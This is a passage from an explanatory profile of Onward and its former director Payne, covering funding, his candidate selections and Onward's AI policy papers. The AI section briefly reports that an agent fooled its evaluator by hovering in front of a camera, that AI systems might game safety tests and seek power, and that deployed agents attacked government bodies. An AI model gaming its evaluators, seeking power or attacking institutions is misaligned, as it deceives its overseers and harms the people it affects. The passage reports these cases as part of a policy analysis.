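Onward replied that it accepted no commissions from companies or government for particular pieces of research, and so had "complete editorial control over our priorities and conclusions". It also pointed out that it had published a report in September 2023 urging the government to decarbonise faster. On its donations page, Onward says all its research funding comes from individuals and foundations.

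The reply fairly answers the charge that oil companies bought Onward's conclusions. Onward had proposed windfall taxes on renewables and more use of oil and coal in the short term, which its oil-company donors are unlikely to have objected to, but it had also proposed faster decarbonisation. Only two of the 17 meetings were with ministers from the energy department, and one of those was about hydrogen, a fuel that gas companies favour. Sunak's government approved Rosebank and new drilling licences, but it had many political reasons to do so, and neither article traces those decisions to Onward.

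The charge about access is harder to answer, because companies were paying to meet politicians and Onward advertised this. A rule against sponsoring individual reports doesn't change that. It also leaves open how much Onward relied on corporate money for other costs, such as salaries and events.

Outsiders can't work that out, because Onward names its donors but doesn't publish how much they give. Twice a year, it lists everyone who gives more than £5,000 a year, according to its *Transparency* page. Several right-wing think tanks disclose less. But openDemocracy's *Who Funds You?* (2023), an audit of 64 organisations, found no income figure for Onward, and only think tanks that published one could get the top three grades, A to C. A group that names all its larger funders can earn a C without giving amounts, so publishing its total income might have lifted Onward out of the bottom two grades.

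The same audit rated Onward's influence as only "medium" in the year when it met ministers more often than any rival. The auditors counted mentions in parliaments and engagement on social media, and acknowledged that this could miss other kinds of influence. Onward worked largely through meetings, so the DeSmog count is probably a better guide to how close it was to Sunak's government.

Onward was already raising money this way before Payne became director, and in 2021 it had more than a dozen corporate partners, including Amazon and the energy company SSE. Payne continued the practice and kept up Onward's contacts with Labour as an election approached. On 10 October 2023, during Labour's conference, he interviewed the shadow minister Nick Thomas-Symonds about the party's past in government at an Onward event, *The challenge of government* (2023). Lucy Powell, another Labour frontbencher,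 gave Onward a complimentary quote to use in its promotional material.

### Looking for a seat

While he ran Onward, Payne was trying to become a Conservative MP. In most British constituencies, local party members choose their candidate from a shortlist, so an applicant who is well known in Westminster can still lose to a councillor. Payne sought at least six nominations and won none.

| Seat | Conservative selected | Winner in July 2024 |
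|---|---|---|
| Selby | Michael Naughton, June 2023 (later withdrew) | Labour |
| West Suffolk | Nick Timothy, 30 July 2023 | Conservative |
| Bromsgrove | Bradley Thomas, July 2023 | Conservative |
| Waveney Valley | Richard Rout, autumn 2023 | Green |
| Bridlington and The Wolds | Charlie Dewhirst, November 2023 | Conservative |
| Surrey Heath | Ed McGuinness, June 2024 | Liberal Democrat |

Payne's first and most public attempt to become a parliamentary candidate was in Selby. He made an early shortlist but not the final three, and ConservativeHome's *Naughton selected in Selby in a very unusual contest* (2023) reported that his omission had overshadowed coverage of the result. The members were choosing a candidate to fight the new Selby seat at the general election. Then Nigel Adams, the MP for Selby and Ainsty, resigned, and the party needed a candidate for a by-election. Naughton stepped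 down within days because of a family emergency. ConservativeHome's *Warburton resigns, Holmes replaces Naughton in Selby and Ainsty* (2023) reported that party headquarters oversaw a second selection with three new names, none of them Payne's. Claire Holmes, a lawyer and local councillor, won the nomination but lost the by-election to Labour on 20 July.

Ten days later Payne lost the Conservative selection in West Suffolk to Timothy, whose career was rather similar. Timothy was a newspaper columnist who had been Theresa May's chief of staff, but he was also believed to have strong family ties to the area, according to ITV News' *Former Theresa May adviser to run as Tory candidate* (2023). In a statement from West Suffolk Conservatives, the local chair told members that the process had been "rigorous, open and transparent".

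Local ties helped elsewhere too. The Waveney Valley candidacy went to a senior Suffolk county councillor, the East Anglian Daily Times reported. Payne probably didn't get far there, since he wasn't among the nine contenders the paper had named earlier, out of an original field of about 200. In Bridlington, members chose the deputy leader of East Riding council from a final five (ConservativeHome's *Dewhirst selected in Bridlington and the Wolds* (2023)).

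None of the six seats was in the North-East, where Payne could have claimed to be local, and none was among the ten he had visited for *Broken Heartlands*. Most had looked fairly safe for the Conservatives, which is presumably why so many people wanted them. His last known attempt was at Surrey Heath, which Gove gave up days after Sunak called the election. Payne had not been selected for a seat when nominations closed on 7 June 2024. Given the results in July, a nomination would have given him only about an even chance of entering parliament.

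### Back to newspapers

The Conservatives' defeat put the ministers Onward had been meeting out of office, and the director's job lost much of its appeal. Payne left that autumn. "I’ve loved every moment of the last two years at Onward," he wrote on Bluesky, adding that he would start at The Times on Monday (probably 2 December 2024).

Sir Simon Clarke had been announced as Payne's successor by 13 January 2025. Clarke had been levelling-up secretary under Truss and had lost his Teesside seat in July 2024. He had publicly called for Sunak to go in January 2024, so he had no particular loyalty to Sunak's Downing Street, which Onward had once been close to.

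Payne still appears to have ties to Onward. Its team page names Gove as chairman of the editorial board and lists alongside him a Times leader writer and columnist who used to direct Onward, a description that fits only Payne. As a leader writer, he helps to write the paper's editorials.

At The Times, Payne writes leaders and a regular column on British policy and politics, and appears on Times Radio as a guest and presenter, according to his literary agency, David Higham Associates. He did a similar mix of work at the FT, and the same caution applies to the unsigned pieces. In his first days at The Times, he shared three of its editorials on Bluesky, two about speeches by Keir Starmer and one about a feed additive that reduces methane from cows. He didn't claim to have written any of them, and journalists often share their paper's work.

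A signed piece is better evidence of what he thinks. In 2025 he reviewed *Bad Education*, in which Matt Goodwin, a political scientist, explains why he left academia and what he believes has gone wrong with universities. Payne's review was sympathetic. He found Goodwin's case about growing intolerance "powerful", but thought the book fell short on universities' wider problems and wanted more policy in it.

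Payne had been growing more interested in how government works before he changed jobs. In late 2024 he praised Kemi Badenoch, the new Conservative leader, for an opening argument about the state, and wrote that how it works "is now much more important than what it does". At the time, some Conservatives were looking back to *Stepping Stones*, a 1977 paper for Margaret Thatcher by John Hoskyns and Norman Strauss, as a model for planning in opposition. Payne warned that the state and society had become much more complicated since the 1970s.

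His third book, *Where Power Lies*, which Pan Macmillan will publish in 2027, is also about how Britain has become ungovernable. For this one he can draw on two years of trying to get ministers to adopt a policy.

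## What Payne and Onward said about artificial intelligence

Payne gave his own view of artificial intelligence (AI) in a column for the i, a national newspaper, in late October 2023, shortly before Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He accepted that the risks were real and called more oversight essential, but thought that missing the benefits might be as dangerous. He argued that AI could ease the pressure on the NHS and the state. He described officials as divided between "doomsters" and optimists.

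His claim about missed benefits is the most debatable. A country that adopts a useful technology late suffers from the delay, perhaps through longer hospital queues, but it can usually catch up. Nobody could reverse the worst disasters that the summit's organisers had in mind, so the comparison only holds if those disasters are very unlikely. It is much more convincing for everyday tools, such as software that sorts hospital referrals.

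Payne had covered Whitehall for years, so his description of the mood there has some value. But many people are both doomsters and optimists. In *The Generative AI Revolution*, an Onward paper from that May, Merali and Merali expected huge economic gains and also took the risk to humanity's survival seriously.

The sources consulted include no signed article by Payne on AI in The Times from 2025 or 2026. Onward released three publications wholly or partly about AI while he was director, but other people wrote them, so they are poor evidence of his views on any particular proposal.

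### A British model and a new regulator

Onward published the Meralis' paper on 3 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shabbir Merali had been a special adviser to the prime minister. Ali Merali was an economics PhD student at Yale who had done research at the Center on Long-Term Risk and similar organisations, which may explain why a paper about growth covers catastrophe at such length. Hawksbee, Payne's deputy, edited the paper.

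The Meralis wrote about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and the foundation models behind it. A foundation model (they call it a "foundational model") is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Meralis divided their case into opportunities, shocks and risks.

Merali and Merali saw AI as an opportunity to raise productivity. British output per worker had grown by only 0.4% a year in the 12 years after the financial crisis. They cited an experiment in which people finished professional writing tasks 40% faster with AI, and a year-long study of customer-service workers whose productivity rose by 14%.

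Their headline figure looks like a mistake, though. They said Goldman Sachs had forecast that generative AI would create $1.5 trillion of value worldwide over ten years, but the Goldman article they cited is titled "Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7%", which would be roughly $7 trillion. In their own chart, 1.5 is the number of percentage points AI adds to annual productivity growth. They probably confused the two, and so understated their own case.

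The shocks would come in the labour market. Earlier machines had mostly replaced routine work, but generative AI threatened lawyers, designers and consultants. The Meralis applied an American estimate to the UK and calculated that AI could affect at least half the tasks of 6.3 million workers. They thought London might suffer most, an unusual conclusion for a think tank so interested in levelling up. Some of their evidence was weak. They took seriously a survey by Resume Builder, a website that helps people write CVs, in which 48% of companies that used ChatGPT, or planned to, said they had already replaced workers with it. Resume Builder ran the survey less than three months after ChatGPT came out.

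On risks, they focused on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values and goals. They borrowed the example of an office-cleaning robot from a 2016 research paper. If its designers reward it for an environment that looks clean, the robot may disable its cameras instead of cleaning. Something similar had already happened at OpenAI, where an AI agent meant to grasp an object learned to fool its human evaluator by hovering between the object and the camera.

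The larger worry is about much more capable systems and combines two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A highly intelligent AI can have almost any goal, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more information and resources. A capable AI might therefore seek power whatever its designers wanted it to do. Merali and Merali also cited a survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an existential risk at 5%.

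They made ten recommendations. The most eye-catching was "GB GPT", a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) in which the government would own at least a majority stake. A British company, or universities working with business, would build it. Jobcentres could use it to suggest vacancies, and the NHS could eventually use it to assess patients' symptoms. The Meralis feared that if public services relied on American models, their owners could change the terms of access or an enemy could tamper with the technology. They also thought that whoever builds a model chooses the values in it.

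They estimated that the first version of GB GPT would cost £200m to £400m, well under a tenth of one per cent of annual government spending. The main problem was keeping up with leading models, whose cost they expected to reach hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They did not want the state to compete with OpenAI at the cutting edge, so GB GPT would have started behind, and it would have needed more money every year or two to avoid falling further back. They also offered an alternative that looked cheaper, in which the government would give grants and other help to several smaller developers in return for domestic ownership and open access.

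Three more proposals dealt with safety:

- **A UK Evaluations Framework.** Developers train models to do well on standard tests, so a government that writes good tests can influence models everywhere. It could also require a minimum score in critical sectors such as healthcare.
- **Monitoring of compute**, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. AI companies and data-centre operators would report how much they used. The government would then try to give safety researchers access to similar amounts.
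- **The Office for Foundational Models (OFFOM).** This single regulator would oversee the models themselves, while existing regulators continued to supervise their use in each sector.

The tests have the same weakness as the cleaning robot's reward. A developer who trains a model to pass a safety test may get one that passes without being safe. The argument for OFFOM is stronger. One chatbot can write advertisements, draft contracts and give medical advice, and no regulator responsible for a single industry can examine the model underneath all three.

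The remaining recommendations covered AI fellowships in government, visas, copyright, more public compute, retraining, and preparations to move some tax from labour to capital. The Meralis acknowledged that taxing new technology "feels counterproductive" in a country short of business investment. They wanted the Treasury to have a plan ready in case jobs disappeared too quickly for people to retrain. They also noted that a government retraining pilot with 103 approved short courses had attracted only 12 people by its first start date.

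Like Payne, they wanted both safety and growth, but they went further and claimed that the trade-off between the two "disappears in practice", because people only adopt systems they trust. This oversimplifies the trade-off. A hospital may well buy more AI once somebody has tested it, but the six-month pause in development that Elon Musk and others had called for in March 2023 would have delayed some benefits, whatever its effect on trust.

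### Whitehall's machinery

Later in 2023, *Wired for Success* asked whether Whitehall could carry out a science and technology policy at all. Sunak had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that February, with about 1,700 staff from two older departments. Allan Nixon, Onward's head of science and technology, and his co-authors, Dickinson and Bektimirova, approved of the new department but thought it lacked power over the rest of government.

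For example, they pointed out that the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet committee that was supposed to drive the policy, had met only sporadically in recent months. The government had last given Ofcom, the communications regulator, a statement of its priorities in 2019. The national AI strategy dated from 2021 and was already out of date. A planned exascale supercomputer, far more powerful than any machine Britain had, was due to go through the Treasury's ordinary business-case process, which would add years to a purchase they thought should take months.

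Most of their ten remedies would give DSIT more money or authority. They wanted to raise national spending on research and development (R&D) to 3.5% of GDP by 2035 and to free DSIT's projects from much of the Treasury's control. The science secretary, rather than Treasury ministers, would approve other departments' research spending. Responsibility for universities would move from the Department for Education to DSIT. A new unit, based on a Singaporean model, would look ahead for important technologies. New laboratories would get faster planning decisions.

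The diagnosis is more convincing than some of the remedies. Treasury checks are slow, but they stop some bad projects, and a department meant to promote technology is not an obvious replacement for a sceptical Treasury. Nixon and colleagues also complained that governments keep changing their plans, yet asked for another transfer of responsibilities between departments months after the last one.

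Ten former ministers endorsed the paper, including Matt Hancock and David Willetts. Willetts and another of the ten, Lord Bethell, sat on the committee that steered Onward's science programme, so not all the endorsements were independent.

### What start-ups wanted

On 26 October 2023, at about the time of Payne's column, Onward launched *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap* with former prime minister Tony Blair's institute and the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies. Nixon, not Payne, was quoted for Onward in the Tony Blair Institute's press release, *Fix funding routes, reform visas and buy more chips*. He said that the government was right to lead on safety but that AI was "also a fantastic force for good". Payne made a similar argument in the i.

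The three organisations drew on conversations with more than 50 founders. In a summary with the same title for the law firm Burges Salmon, Nicole Simpson sets out four areas of complaint and 13 recommendations.

| Area | Founders' complaint | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Raising money was their biggest worry | Carry out and extend the Mansion House Compact, a pledge by pension firms to invest more in private companies; renew the Enterprise Investment Scheme, a tax relief for investors in small companies, beyond 2025; create a single R&D tax credit |
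| Talent | American salaries and British visas | Widen the High Potential Individual visa; agree a youth mobility scheme with the US; simplify two other visas; make it easier to form companies out of university research |
| Compute | Cost and availability | Expand national capacity and partnerships with suppliers; fund research into alternatives, including quantum technologies |
| Regulation | Fear of over-regulation, and slow progress on promised schemes | Give existing regulators more capacity; issue guidance on AI; work towards common international rules; speed up "sandboxes", where companies test products under a regulator's supervision |

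Founders stand to gain from cheaper capital and lighter rules, so the list is unsurprising. They knew best what was holding up their own companies, but were less well placed to judge how much regulation the public needed.

### Whether the papers contradict each other

The May paper and the October roadmap seem to differ on regulation. In a white paper that March, the government had proposed leaving AI mainly to existing regulators, with some central support. Merali and Merali wrote that this "will not be enough" and called for OFFOM. Five months later, Onward and its partners urged the government to make the sector-by-sector approach work. They reported founders' fears that attention to safety would lead to rules that would "stifle the sector", and none of their 13 recommendations was for a new regulator.

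The two positions fit together best if OFFOM regulates models and other regulators deal with products. OFFOM would have monitored the handful of large companies that build the most powerful models. Many British start-ups build products on top of those models. A start-up selling software to law firms could answer to the legal regulators and have little to do with OFFOM. It might benefit from OFFOM's work, since the model it relied on would already have been checked. The Meralis explicitly left uses to the sectoral regulators. Onward's partner, the Tony Blair Institute, called the government's work on frontier risk both "narrow and specific" and necessary in *The UK Must Embrace AI* (2023), a commentary for the launch. The institute objected to using that work as a reason to regulate everything else.

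This reading makes sense as policy, but it doesn't remove all the tension. Some British start-ups, such as Stability AI, built foundation models and would have come under OFFOM. Onward's emphasis had also changed before October. In *Wired for Success*, Nixon and colleagues proposed giving the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which existing regulators coordinate, a legal basis and more members. They did not propose a new AI regulator. By then the government had set up an AI taskforce and announced the summit, so Onward may reasonably have thought it could press less for AI safety. Still, the roadmap gave no sign that Onward had published a call for OFFOM in May.

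### What became of the proposals

The evaluations proposal came closest to succeeding. The Meralis had hoped that the government's new £100m taskforce would start building a British model. The taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, focused on safety instead, and in November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models, but it is a research organisation within government and can't order companies to change them.

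GB GPT's closest successor is Sovereign AI, a state investment fund. It has £500m and invests between £1m and £10m in each start-up it backs, according to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). It also offers each company fast-tracked visas and up to a million hours on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. That is enough to run about 114 chips continuously for a year. The fund is much closer to the Meralis' alternative of helping several smaller developers than to a national model. It resulted from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which Matt Clifford wrote in January 2025. Clifford had initially led the taskforce and sat on Onward's science steering committee. His link to Onward makes some influence plausible, but many other people were asking for sovereign AI by then.

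The single main R&D tax credit proposed in the roadmap took effect in April 2024 at the recommended 20% rate, though the Treasury was already working on it. The government also granted the proposed extension of the Enterprise Investment Scheme, which now runs to 2035. Progress on sandboxes has been slower. In January 2026 the Startup Coalition was still urging ministers to speed them up, as MLex's *UK should rush out AI sandboxes to allow startups to flourish* (2026) reported.

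Whitehall remained inconsistent. Labour shelved the exascale supercomputer in August 2024 and revived the project in June 2025. In October 2026 the government published *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, under the name of a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so ministers had evidently redrawn the departments again.

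On copyright, Merali and Merali wanted companies to be free to train AI on protected work unless the owner opted out, but Britain has kept its stricter rules. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported Narayan's argument that these rules make it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told the website Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim but probably not a criminal charge. The Meralis had expected Getty Images' case against Stability AI to settle much of this, but Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

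Some of the 2023 forecasts already look dated. The Meralis thought Britain might soon worry about falling prices, but inflation was still 3.8% in September 2025. They also quoted the forecasting website Metaculus, where the expected date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, had moved from 2057 to 2032 in a single year. They were right to pay attention to that shift. They mentioned self-improving AI mainly as something that might follow general intelligence. By November 2026 AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and the AI Security Institute saw evidence that this was speeding up development, according to the letter that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to MPs in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

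Misbehaving AI is also no longer mainly hypothetical. Breese described reports that agents from American AI companies had acted unpredictably and attacked government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham responded to the wider risks by calling for an international principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue a global code through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, which is close to the international leadership that the Meralis recommended.

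Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, which was roughly OFFOM's job. At Labour's 2026 party conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", but a regulator with OFFOM's powers would very likely need one.
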